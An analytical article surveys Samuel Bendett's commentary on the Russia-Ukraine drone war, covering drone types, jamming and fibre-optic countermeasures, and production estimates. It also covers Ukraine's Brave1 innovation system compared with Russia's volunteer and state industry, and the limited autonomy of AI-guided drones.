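# Samuel Bendett on Ukraine's drone industry and AI-enabled autonomy

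## Samuel Bendett and the drone war in Ukraine

Samuel Bendett is a US-based analyst of Russian military technology who focuses on drones, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). Drones are uncrewed vehicles that an operator steers remotely, sometimes with help from software. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in enormous numbers since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the defence press often quotes Bendett on the subject.

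Bendett works mainly as an adviser in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a research organisation near Washington. He has native fluency in Russian, according to his CNA staff profile, *Samuel Bendett*. He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and a non-resident senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both Washington think tanks. According to CNAS's *Samuel Bendett*, he previously worked at the National Defense University, where he did research for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Gregory Allen, who hosted CSIS's public event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* on 28 May 2025, said there that Bendett had been a leading researcher on Russian uncrewed systems for over a decade, since long before the topic was popular in Washington.

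Bendett came to study Ukraine's drones through his work on Russia's. In August 2022 he was still writing about Russian programmes, in *The Ukraine war and its impact on Russian development of autonomous weapons* (Bendett, 2022). At the CSIS event he covered Russia, while Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, covered Ukraine. Much of what he says about Ukraine is a comparison with Russia, which he knows better.

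The texts and talks on Ukraine date from 2023 to 2026. *Roles and Implications of AI in the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict* (Bendett 2023), published by the website Russia Matters in July 2023, compared the two armies' use of AI. Two essays for institutes at the US Military Academy at West Point followed in early 2025, one for the Modern War Institute in January and one in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) in February. Bendett wrote both with David Kirichenko, a research fellow at the Henry Jackson Society in London, so the views in them cannot be attributed to Bendett alone. For the second, they also interviewed the commander of a Ukrainian aerial reconnaissance unit, a different kind of evidence from Bendett's usual material.

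Most of the remaining sources are interviews and discussions. Bendett answered three questions on the Center for the National Interest's podcast *The Drone War Over Ukraine (w/ Samuel Bendett)*, which CNAS's *Droning On* (2025) lists under 19 May, nine days before the CSIS event. Jacobsen's longer interview with him, *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, appeared in International Policy Digest that December. Bendett also co-hosts live audio discussions on the social network X. Kryzhanivska (2026), who writes the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, joined one on Ukrainian combat robots in February 2026. In August 2026 he appeared on the Drone Wars Podcast, an appearance CNAS listed under the heading *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026).

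### Reading an information war

Bendett works from public material: official statements, state media, Russian military journals, and the videos and commentary that circulate on messaging platforms. In the podcast for the Center for the National Interest, he warned that this material shows only a fraction of what happens. Each side displays its successes and tries to make the other look less capable. He compares the footage with state and official media reports on the same developments, which he believes gives a fairly sophisticated but still incomplete picture.

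In the 2023 essay, Bendett checked claims about AI in Russian drones against how soldiers used them. That June, Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram reported that the Lancet-3, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, was using neural networks to recognise targets in its own video. One Lancet would supposedly scout and send images to a second, which would strike. Bendett found this technically credible but pointed out that other Russian drones, the ZALA or the Orlan-10, usually did the Lancet's scouting. Observers had also worried in 2022 that a companion drone, the KUB-BLA, could pick targets by itself. Bendett replied that its rare and often ineffective use had not confirmed this.

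The word "AI" needs the same care. Allen recalled at the CSIS event that, seven or eight years earlier, he had been excited by machine-translated Russian documents about military AI, and Bendett had to explain the term to him. In US military usage, AI nearly always means machine learning, in which software learns from examples. Russian writers may also use the word for older automation that follows rules written by a programmer. Allen gave this warning and credited Bendett for it. Bendett added that Russian announcements and images are part of an information competition, so analysts have to scrutinise what they do and do not mean.

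Bendett told Jacobsen that public material on Russian military AI was plentiful before 2022 but had since shrunk sharply. Russia's Ministry of Defence announced a military AI centre in 2022, and he had heard nothing about it since. Three quarters of a Russian article on the subject might now be a summary of Western programmes. He sometimes needs a VPN or semi-restricted sources to find anything new. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also mentions limited visibility.

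Bendett fills part of the gap by extrapolating from Ukraine. If Ukraine is pursuing some use of AI, he assumes that Russia is too, since Russian officials announced similar aims before the invasion. This is reasonable as a guess about intentions, but much weaker as evidence that a given Russian system exists or works. Ukraine is not fully open either. After Kyiv announced that it had AI systems, Bendett saw only a few small updates, and he attributed the scarcity mainly to operational security.

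### The drones and the jamming

The most common attack weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Many carry explosives and blow up on impact. Bondar said at the CSIS event that they cost $200 to $1,000 on average and usually have a range of 5 to 15 kilometres. Builders use the drone as a general-purpose frame, adding different attachments so it can drop bombs, scout, or relay radio signals to other drones. To carry the extra equipment, frames have grown from 7 inches in 2022 to as much as 13.

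Reconnaissance drones find targets and watch the results. Soldiers on both sides still rely on the Mavic, a quadcopter from the Chinese consumer brand DJI, at short range, and Russia flies fixed-wing types such as the Orlan and Supercam over longer distances. Ukraine also has heavy multirotor bombers, nicknamed "Baba Yaga", which began as crop sprayers and can return to reload.

Long-range drones hit cities, energy sites and military targets far behind the front. Russia's main type is the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed. Bendett put its price at between $20,000 and $70,000 and its range at several hundred to more than 1,500 kilometres. Bondar cited a claim by President Volodymyr Zelensky that Ukraine's long-range drones can reach 3,000 kilometres. Interceptor drones are built to bring down other drones. The charity that buys one Ukrainian model says the drone costs under $2,000 and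 can stop a Geran. The KSE Institute, a research body at the Kyiv School of Economics, dates the active development of interceptors in Ukraine only to 2025.

Most of these drones depend on radio. An FPV drone uses it to send video to the pilot and receive commands, so a jammer that floods those frequencies with noise cuts the pilot off. Jamming can also drown out the satellite signals that a drone uses to find its position. Before 2022, Bendett said at CSIS, Russia built large jammers on vehicles. Their strong emissions made them easy targets, so the emphasis moved to backpack jammers. Jamming works best as one of several layers of defense. Operators first listen for signals to identify nearby drones, then jam the hostile ones, and troops with shotguns and nets deal with the rest. When units fail to tell each other what they are flying, they shoot down their own side's drones, and Bendett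 thinks this accounts for part of the high losses.

The simplest way round jamming is a cable. A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin line behind it as it flies, and video and commands travel along the line, so there is no radio link to break. Bondar said that the picture is also better than over radio. The price is weight, because the spool takes up lifting capacity that could have gone to explosives. Ukrainian makers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometres. The defender is left with shotguns and physical barriers. (The other way round jamming is to have software take over some of the flying, which Bondar called much harder.)

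Bendett's central claim about the effect of drones is that they make it harder to attack with massed troops. An army trying to break through a defended line has traditionally gathered armour, infantry and artillery at one point and struck before the enemy could respond. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes the same approach and argues that drones, satellites and other sensors have undermined it by making surprise much harder. Bendett describes a "kill box" that extends 10 or 15 kilometres from the line of contact and up to 2,000 or 3,000 feet in the air, into which the two sides send hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Anything that moves there can be seen and then attacked by several drones at once. He told the Center for the National Interest that one trained crew can hold off an advancing platoon or even a company, from a few dozen soldiers to more than a hundred.

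In their essay for the Lieber Institute, Bendett and Kirichenko give an example from the battle for Velyka Novosilka. A Ukrainian captain recalled that ten drones attacked a Ukrainian tank almost as soon as it moved near the front and set it on fire. Russian infantry there advanced in groups of three to five.

Bendett says this transparency is why the war became one of slow attrition, but his own chronology supports a narrower claim. He dates the recognition that the war would be stationary to mid-2022, and by Bondar's count Ukraine made only about 800,000 drones in all of 2023. Drones arrived in the millions after the front had begun to stabilize, so they better explain why neither side has broken the stalemate than how it started. Bendett also notes that drones substitute for artillery shells where shells are in short supply, but that a shell is far more destructive than any single drone.

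### How many drones

Russia probably began the invasion with about 2,000 drones, Bendett said at CSIS, citing official publications. Both sides now count their drones in millions. The newest Ukrainian total comes from Zelensky, who said the country makes 10 million a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, July 2026). The figures below do not all measure the same thing.

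| Year | Side | Number of drones | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ukraine | about 800,000 | produced | Bondar, at CSIS |
| 2024 | Ukraine | 2 million | produced | Bondar, at CSIS |
| 2024 | Ukraine | about 1.5 million | used | Bendett, at CSIS |
| 2024 | Russia | up to 4 million | used | Bendett, at CSIS |
| 2024 | each side | 1.4 to 1.6 million | fielded | Bendett, for the Center for the National Interest |
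| 2025 | Ukraine | up to 5 million | planned production | Bondar, at CSIS |
| 2026 | Ukraine | 10 million a year | produced | Zelensky, in Struck-Feshchenko |

Bendett's two accounts of 2024 agree on Ukraine. They also fit Bondar's figure, since an army need not fly every drone its factories make in a year. On Russia, his higher figure is at least two and a half times the lower, though he gave both in the same month, and he named no source for either. The lower figure is close to the roughly 1.4 million drones that President Vladimir Putin announced as Russia's production for 2024, which Bendett and Kirichenko had quoted for the Modern War Institute.

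The higher figure could include drones made outside the official factories. CSIS's *Samuel Bendett* lists a December 2023 Forbes article about a Russian volunteer group making a thousand FPV drones a day, or 365,000 a year at that rate. The four million may instead be production capacity. In February 2025, Bendett and Kirichenko reported that Ukraine's industry could make up to four million drones a year and that Russia was reportedly matching that pace. Either way, only the higher figure supports the idea that Russia flew far more drones than Ukraine in 2024.

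The KSE Institute estimated that Ukraine produced $6.3 billion worth of aerial drones in 2025, up 137% on 2024. Spread over Bondar's five million drones, that is about $1,260 each, a plausible average for many cheap FPV drones and a smaller number of expensive long-range ones, so the two figures are roughly consistent. The institute considers its estimate conservative. Military units also sign their own contracts, thousands of charities buy drones, and some brigades assemble their own, which don't appear in any statistics.

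The most recent official figures are from 11 October 2026, when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that orders placed by its procurement agency since January had reached 5.5 times their level at the same point in 2025, and deliveries almost 3.7 times. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, describes this as a jump in production. But a rise to 3.7 times is an increase of 270%, and the agency's figures cover state purchases, which could grow partly because the state now buys what units and charities used to buy. The figures are consistent with Zelensky's 10 million but don't confirm it.

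Russia's Ministry of Defence says its supply of drones to the army has also more than doubled compared with 2025, according to a July 2026 headline on the *drone warfare* page of Sputnik, a Russian state news site. The headline does not include a 2025 figure, and estimates for 2024 range from 1.4 million to 4 million, so it is hard to work out how many drones the increase represents.

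## Ukraine's drone industry and Brave1, compared with Russia's system

### Why Ukraine moved first

Ukraine's arms industry was not nimble in 2014 and 2015, when a single state conglomerate, Ukroboronprom, controlled it. A speaker in CSIS's *Defense Industrial Base Lessons from Russia-Ukraine* complained that Ukroboronprom put export sales ahead of arming Ukraine's soldiers. Around the time of the 2022 invasion, the government tried to break up and privatise the conglomerate.

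Most of the drone makers developed outside that system. Early in the full-scale war, front-line drone units were badly short of money, and volunteers raised most of the shortfall, according to OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw. Private assembly spread quickly, much of it in home workshops. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy* counts fewer than ten manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 by 2026. Snake Island Institute's *Ukraine's Defense Industry by the Numbers* (2026) counts around 1,500 firms, but that figure covers all defence technology.

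Bendett's explanation also begins with volunteers. His fullest comparison of the two countries is *The Strange Rise and Fall of Russia's Crowd Sourced Defense Industry* (2026), written with Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military at the Carnegie Endowment. Bendett and Kofman argue that Ukrainian civil society kept expanding its efforts to make up for a weak state. Ukraine also received a lot of informal aid, while Russian volunteers depended on money raised at home. For the Modern War Institute, Bendett and Kirichenko added that Ukraine had little choice but to use as much technology as it could, because it had far fewer soldiers than Russia along an 800-mile front.

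Bendett said at the CSIS event that the cycle of research, development and testing had shrunk from years to weeks, or at most several months. He was talking about the war in general, not Ukraine alone. According to Bendett and Kofman, a Russian state order takes at least six years, including two of research and development, two of design and refinement, and then testing and acceptance. They say Ukraine updates its weapons every three months.

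These two figures measure different things, since developing a new weapon takes longer than revising one already in use. They show how slow Russia's official route is, but they exaggerate Ukraine's lead over Russia's small developers, who can also update their products quickly.

Another common explanation is that Ukrainian soldiers tell manufacturers directly what to change. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a Carnegie paper by former Ukrainian defence minister Zagorodnyuk (2026), describes close ties between front-line units and manufacturers, and some research inside combat formations. Bendett and Kofman describe similar contact in Russia, where many developers prefer to deal with particular commanders.

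Bendett credits Ukraine with moving first on sea drones controlled through the Starlink satellite network. He told International Policy Digest that Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones at scale, against Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and that Ukraine then adopted them.

### Western help with early AI

Bendett gives Western companies much of the credit for Ukraine's early success with AI. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that American and other Western assistance had made this success possible, and that it was unclear whether Ukraine would have done as well without it. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, combined satellite images and social media posts to help find targets, and its chief executive said it was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Clearview AI supplied facial recognition, which the Ukrainian military used to identify dead Russian soldiers.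 Primer's software analysed unencrypted Russian radio conversations. Planet Labs, BlackSky and Maxar provided satellite imagery.

Nearly all of these products helped people sort through information, and none of them flew a drone. The essay is therefore evidence that Ukraine depended on Western companies for intelligence analysis, but it contains much less evidence about the origins of Ukraine's FPV industry. Bendett also named Ukrainian software, including Kropyva, a program for sharing information on the battlefield. In his view, the military adopted commercial tools quickly because it had no time for long procurement cycles or years of testing. The companies benefited too, since they could try their products in a war between comparable armies, where previously they had relied mostly on simulations.

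Western money has since begun to reach drone makers more directly. By June 2026 Ukraine had attracted more than €100 million for joint defence-innovation programmes with foreign partners, according to Delo.ua's *Україна запускає Brave International*. Much of this work goes through Brave1.

### How Brave1 works

Bendett and Kirichenko mention Brave1 in only one sentence of their Modern War Institute essay. They call it a coordination platform that Ukraine's government set up, and say it plays "an important role in helping the private sector". The details below come from Brave1, Ukrainian ministries, news reports and foreign partners.

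The government set up Brave1 in 2023. Its chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said in a July 2026 interview with РБК-Україна, *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*, that different parts of the armed forces had worked with different manufacturers, and no manufacturer could talk to every unit. He said the state wanted one organisation to connect them all with investors, universities and ministries. He named the founders as the ministries of digital transformation, defence, economy and strategic industries, and the National Security and Defense Council. InVenture's *Brave1 and NATO Allocate €10 Million for Anti-Drone Technology Program* also lists the military's General Staff.

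A company can register its product on Brave1 and apply for a grant. After two and a half years, by Brave1's count, 2,300 manufacturers had registered more than 4,800 products, Censor.net reported in *Brave1 launches new grant programme for Ukrainian component manufacturers*. Ordinary grants run from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (very roughly $11,000 to $180,000), depending on how mature the technology is. The military helps choose the grant subjects. The current list of subjects has 53 priorities in nine areas, according to *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

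Applicants to one programme funded by the European Union go through a compliance review and an assessment of their product's military value, then pitch to a committee, according to EEAS's *EU4UA Defence Tech*. The committee includes people from Brave1, the defence ministry, the General Staff and the EU's defence innovation office in Kyiv. Winners can spend the money on building a prototype, testing it and protecting their intellectual property. A separate platform, Test in Ukraine, offers trials in real conditions, and a planned French-Ukrainian grant scheme will also use it, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine, France to Launch Joint Defense-Tech Startup Grant Program*.

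In April 2025 Brave1 opened an online marketplace, Brave1 Market, where military units choose equipment and pay for it from their own budgets. Nataliia Kushnerska, then Brave1's director, said in Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military* that the aim was to get inventions to the battlefield faster. According to Grey Dynamics, units can also pay with "e-points", which they earn for results they confirm on video. This gives the most successful units more to spend, and manufacturers a reason to make what those units want. Hrytseniuk told РБК-Україна that purchases with e-points alone had held at about 5 billion hryvnias a month since the spring of 2026.

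The newest part is the Brave1 Dataroom, which Brave1 and Palantir launched in January 2026, according to InVenture. Developers use it to train AI models on data from the war. Ukraine's armed forces have a great deal of this data, but a start-up would struggle to collect enough by itself. Palantir's role means some of the dependence Bendett described in 2023 has continued.

By September 2026 Brave1 had awarded more than 1,000 grants worth 6.2 billion hryvnias, or roughly $140 million, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн*. Hrytseniuk admits that this is small compared with what the military spends on finished weapons. Brave1 Market sold more than 35 billion hryvnias' worth of drones in about a year, over five times the value of all the grants since 2023. He argues that a small grant can still be worthwhile if it makes a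 mass-produced weapon cheaper or more effective. For example, a year before the interview, Brave1 began promoting remote-control technology that lets a pilot sit in a bunker far from the antenna, which he says is now standard for interceptor drones.

The grants have also been getting larger. In its first two and a half years, Brave1 awarded more than 700 grants worth 2.6 billion hryvnias. By the summer of 2026, the total had reached 5.8 billion across nearly 1,000 grants, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*. The fewer than 300 new grants were worth about 3.2 billion hryvnias, an average of more than 10 million each, which is above the ceiling for an ordinary grant. The increase is probably due to heavier industrial projects. In one competition, the government promised 620 million hryvnias to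 six makers of explosives, and Brave1 now plans grants of more than 100 million per project for technologies such as radars and laser air defence.

### Contracts within a week, and a "zoo"

Bondar told the CSIS audience that Ukraine's government had stopped trying to lead innovation and had started making it easier for others. The defence ministry simplified the steps for taking commercial technology into service, which matters because grants and a marketplace would achieve little if the army took years to approve each purchase. A buyer can now test, evaluate and select a system and sign a contract within a week.

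The drawback of this openness is what Ukrainians call a "zoo" of technology. Hundreds of manufacturers supply systems that may not exchange data with one another or with the software that shows commanders the battlefield. Each new model also has its own controls and spare parts.

Bondar said that Ukraine created its Unmanned Systems Forces partly to deal with this. They are a separate branch of the military, but she said their main job is to collect experience from different units and spread it along the front. They also tell soldiers in the trenches what is available, and write guidelines and standards. Bondar dated the branch to 2023, but Bendett and Kirichenko write that President Zelensky signed the decree in February 2024 and appointed Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi as commander that June.

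Ukraine's "zoo" of different drone models is hard to get rid of because the freedom that produces it also makes the system fast. Brave1 Market lets every unit pick its own equipment, which could easily add more models. Georgetown Security Studies Review still lists standardisation among the things Ukraine needs to keep its industry competitive.

### Russia's large firms and its volunteers

In Russia, by contrast, a few large defence companies received most of the money and attention before 2022, Bendett said at the CSIS event. They worked on expensive combat aircraft and sensor-laden ground robots, and were under no pressure to work quickly. The military had planned to test much of this equipment in exercises during 2022, but after invading Ukraine it found that it needed a very different approach.

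It also lacked basic supplies. One volunteer group, KatyaValya, recalls a soldier's early request for boots, sleeping bags, cigarettes, raincoats and radios. Bendett and Kofman explain that units could not requisition small drones or civilian radios because neither was on their official equipment lists. Friends, families and volunteers bought them instead. By autumn 2022, some campaigns were raising 460 million rubles, about $6 million, a month.

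The effort became known as the People's VPK, from the Russian abbreviation for "military-industrial complex". By 2023 it included start-ups that built drones and schools that taught soldiers to fly them. Bendett described it at CSIS as the first semblance of a private military industry in Russia's history. It was still much smaller than both Ukraine's equivalent and Russia's state arms industry.

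Russian officials were suspicious of the People's VPK at first, but came to see its value. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said in December 2024 that the ministry's usual procedures made it "extremely difficult" to supply troops quickly. He said the army had received more than 65 People's VPK projects since that April, including 31 types of aerial drone. The amount of money involved is much less certain. Putin spoke of 83 billion rubles in donations for uncrewed technology, while other officials suggested 350 billion.

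Inventors still complain about the official route. Aleksei Chadaev, a prominent volunteer, said friends had built an explosive sea drone for a tenth of the cost of Ukraine's Magura. To sell it to the ministry, they would have to pay for a prototype, improve it after the first tests and then submit another, which could take years. Chadaev expected the state to adopt the drone after the war.

The ministry's main answer was Rubicon, a drone warfare centre it founded on 2 August 2024. FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes it as partly a response to Ukraine's innovative drone units. Rubicon fights and trains other units. According to Bendett and Kofman, it also tests and selects products from the People's VPK. Bondar writes in an April 2026 CSIS report on Russia that Rubicon absorbed existing volunteer formations and modelled itself partly on Project Archangel, a volunteer training network.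 Rubicon's operators travel along the front to set up local drone schools. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics, including more attacks on the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drones depend on.

In December 2024, ten months after Zelensky's decree, Russia announced its own drone branch. A few weeks later, Bendett and Kirichenko predicted that Rubicon would be at the centre of it. Russia formally established the branch in 2025, and they were right about Rubicon, which Bondar calls the branch's flagship formation.

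### Chinese parts on both sides

Both industries rely on China. Bendett and Kofman say that imported Chinese components allowed Russia and Ukraine to develop drones and jammers quickly. Both countries also rely on quadcopters from the Chinese company DJI. At the CSIS event, Allen said that China claimed to have cut off both countries. Bendett replied, "No, not really," since soldiers could still buy the drones in shops and online. Neither country had built a real replacement. One problem is that manufacturers that give up cheap Chinese parts usually have to charge more. Brave1 now offers grants to Ukrainian component makers.

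Bondar's report examined 705 parts relevant to AI from Russian drones that Ukraine had recovered, using a database kept by Ukrainian military intelligence. US companies had made more than half of them, and Chinese companies less than 9%. The electronics that make AI possible are therefore more often American, but this doesn't contradict Bendett's point about Chinese components, because Bondar counted only processors, memory and sensors, not motors, batteries or frames. She also assigned each part to the country where its manufacturer has its headquarters, so a chip counted as American may have reached Russia through a Chinese dealer. CSIS identifies China as the main channel for such parts. The database covers only Russian weapons, so it cannot show whether Ukraine's drones have a similar mix.

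### How different are the two systems?

Zagorodnyuk calls Ukraine's model "distributed, bottom-up" and Russia's centralised, with the state dominant in steering, producing and scaling up new weapons. This is hard to reconcile with Bendett's emphasis on Russian volunteers and start-ups. Bondar's report helps resolve the disagreement by tracing individual Russian drones from their designers to the front.

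The strongest evidence for Bendett's view is the Molniya, a simple Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers designed it in garage workshops. The government then paid to expand production and had a company called Sudoplatov oversee it. An early Molniya reportedly cost about $300, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

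Kronshtadt, a private company that depended heavily on state contracts, did much worse. It had promoted plans for drone swarms since 2021, yet Bondar found no public evidence that it had fielded one. By August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

Each description fits a different stage. Many of Russia's useful designs come from below, as Bendett says. The state then decides which to finance and mass-produce, and it sets national policy from the top, so Zagorodnyuk is right about that part. Volunteers mattered most when the army had few drones. By April 2026, Bendett and Kofman judged that the state funded and organised almost all drone acquisition, and that the People's VPK had largely become part of the state effort. That month, Shafiro, Young and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for the Study of War similarly reported that Russia was increasingly centralising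 drone procurement, with likely benefits and drawbacks.

Ukraine has also moved somewhat towards central control. Grey Dynamics describes the country's drone economy as swinging between decentralised agility and central correction. The Unmanned Systems Forces are one such correction, and Brave1 is becoming another. Brave1 once considered almost any idea, but now directs money to priorities it sets with the military. It has also signed agreements with Airbus and Saab because it thinks small firms alone are not enough.

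The two systems are therefore converging, with small teams inventing drones and the state paying for mass production. Ukrainian brigades can still spend their own budgets and e-points on whichever drones they prefer, whereas in Russia official centres such as Rubicon and large companies such as Kalashnikov do much of the selection. In 2025, Kalashnikov signed agreements to develop or mass-produce volunteers' designs.

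Success also carries more risk for Russian developers than for Ukrainian ones. Bendett and Kofman call the Russian system "fundamentally predatory" and cite an attempt in September 2023 to seize a volunteer drone workshop in Crimea. They expect well-connected businesses to buy out or take over most of the People's VPK after the war. CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* describes a related obstacle inside the army, whose institutions treat initiative and delegation as threats.

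This limits what Russia can gain by copying Ukraine's institutions. As of early 2026, Russia's defence ministry had launched "accelerator" platforms to connect developers with soldiers. Bendett and Kofman see these partly as an attempt to imitate Brave1, but they could not tell how many developers trusted the platforms or had even heard of them. Many developers still went straight to a commander they knew, which was easier and let them avoid official corruption.

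## How autonomous Ukraine's drones are

People use the word "autonomous" for drones with very different abilities. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Ukrainian law doesn't define the term, as Bondar explains in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukrainians often call a drone autonomous simply because it has no crew or because software handles one part of the flight.

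### Four separate functions

Autonomous navigation lets a drone find its way without an operator's link or satellite signals. An onboard computer works out the drone's position by matching the camera's view to stored maps and satellite images. Ukraine's long-range drones need this to cross a band of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. When Bondar wrote her study in early 2025, the Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route alone, but an operator mostly handled the final approach.

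Target recognition software detects objects in the drone's video, classifies them as trucks or soldiers, for example, and tracks them from frame to frame. Bondar reported that its average range in combat had grown from 300 metres to a kilometre. The software can run while a pilot flies the drone by hand, in which case it only changes what the pilot sees on the screen.

Terminal guidance flies the drone through the last part of an attack on a target that an operator has already approved. Bondar calls it "last-mile navigation" and treats it as part of autonomous navigation. The software can store the image the operator chose and follow it without identifying what the target is.

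Swarming means that drones coordinate with one another. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) gives a strict definition from Serhii Kupriienko, head of the Ukrainian software company Swarmer. In his view, every drone in a swarm must have complete information about the others and be able to make decisions independently, and the swarm must have no leader whose loss would stop it. If one drone fails, the others take over its task. Under this definition, a hundred drones launched together, each with its own pilot, would not be a swarm.

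Ukrainian companies often sell these functions as separate modules. A typical module is smaller than a bar of soap and contains a chip, its software and sometimes a camera. When Bondar interviewed Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the company was making a module for FPV drones, and the module cost about $50 to $100. A cheap drone can therefore have good terminal guidance but no ability to choose a target.

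### One attack

In October 2026, reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched The Fourth Law test its Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with terminal guidance, in a field outside Kyiv. The drone carried no explosive, and its target was an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A pilot with the call sign Professor steered the drone with a control stick. He selected the car, and a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on. He then let go of the stick, and the drone followed the moving car by itself. The software is designed to fly the last 500 metres.

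In combat, the pilot may also have to fly through jamming on the way. Bondar describes how pilots do this with the VGI-9, another Ukrainian guidance system. If interference disrupts the link, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and hands over control. If the link still works after that, the pilot can make small corrections, such as steering towards a tank's thinner armour.

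The operator decides where to send the drone, what it should attack and when the software should take over steering. If jamming has cut the link, the operator can no longer call off the attack, even if someone unexpected walks into the drone's path. There was still a human in the loop, because the operator approved that particular attack.

### Bendett's assessments from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, Bendett thought AI mattered in Ukraine mainly for data analysis. He called it "an enabler and not the tip-of-the-spear solution", since infantry were still winning and losing ground in slow fighting that resembled the world wars. Operators made the final decisions. Drones already flew in groups controlled by one or several pilots, and he considered true swarms a natural next step.

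Bendett and Kirichenko were more optimistic about Ukraine's progress in their January 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute. About ten Ukrainian companies were competing to sell AI products to the state. Officials said Ukrainian forces were using dozens of domestic AI systems to guide drones to their targets without a pilot, despite heavy jamming. Bendett and Kirichenko expected Ukraine to field AI-enabled swarms that year.

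It also described the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, which had earmarked almost 4,000 for Ukraine. The HX-2 could apparently search for a target, identify it again after losing sight of it, and attack without a continuous data link. An operator would stay "in or on the loop", which could mean either approving each attack or only supervising, with the ability to intervene.

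Bendett was more cautious at the CSIS event that May. He said people used "swarm" for any group of drones, and there was almost always at least one operator behind each drone. He was mainly describing Russian training, but he applied the point to the battlefield generally. Russia's AI drones could lock on to a target and fly the final stretch, as Ukraine's could, but an operator still had to approve the target.

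In his December 2025 interview with Jacobsen, Bendett said that humans still controlled most drones on both sides and that nobody had yet seen the fully autonomous swarms that had been expected. Ukraine had made limited use of technology such as Swarmer's. According to Ukrainian reports, operators worried that AI systems adapted too slowly to small, rapid changes, to which human intuition could often respond better.

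Bendett attributed the slow progress to a battlefield full of countermeasures. He also said those countermeasures make it attractive to reduce a drone's dependence on its operator. Both can be true because jamming is a reason to use terminal guidance, while decoys and camouflage make target recognition less reliable.

### Two million hours of footage

Recognition software learns from examples, and Ukraine has a huge supply of them. By December 2024, systems that collect video from front-line drones had gathered about two million hours, and Bendett told Jacobsen that the total had probably grown since. Developers can use the footage to train models for target recognition and tactical analysis, and to assess how well weapons work. Bendett argues that a drone needs varied data to cope with a complicated battlefield, and that no data is more varied than Ukraine's.

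Bendett does not think this guarantees that the drone will behave correctly. Even people with good intuition often lose their bearings in these conditions, and a machine may do no better. More training data probably improves its chances. Jacobsen asked whether developers could expand the archive with simulated battles. Bendett thought some extrapolation was possible, but he said he did not know how it would be done and deferred to people who work directly with the technology.

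Bondar's CSIS study gives an example of how a large dataset can fail. In 2022, a volunteer team that later became the defence ministry's Avengers project trained models on video of Russian equipment from fixed cameras along major roads. After Russian forces left northern Ukraine, the team had to work with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different angles, sizes and resolutions. The old models became much less useful, and more video from the same roads would not have fixed this.

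The footage also can't be used for training until people label the objects in it, so less is ready than the number of hours suggests. The ministry needed volunteers and private companies to help with the labeling. Avengers keeps a set of test images, including tanks under nets or hidden in bushes, to check how often its models make mistakes. It found that several small models, each built for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

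Small models can also run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly. Quick retraining partly addresses Bendett's concern about rapid change, but it works over days or weeks, so it doesn't help a drone that encounters something unfamiliar in mid-flight. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type.

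Companies are still looking for more footage. In June 2026, Hale reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of video from the war to train AI drones.

### The case for scepticism in 2025

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published five days after the CSIS event, concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw", complaining that cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. Terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly further, but it was hard to get a quadcopter close enough to a target to use it.

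Russia had similar problems. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both countries put more effort into fibre-optic drones instead.

The manufacturer's complaint about 500 metres is hard to reconcile with Bondar's average of a kilometre. Different cameras and targets could explain some of the difference. Bondar also relied heavily on interviews with companies and officials who had reasons to describe the technology favourably.

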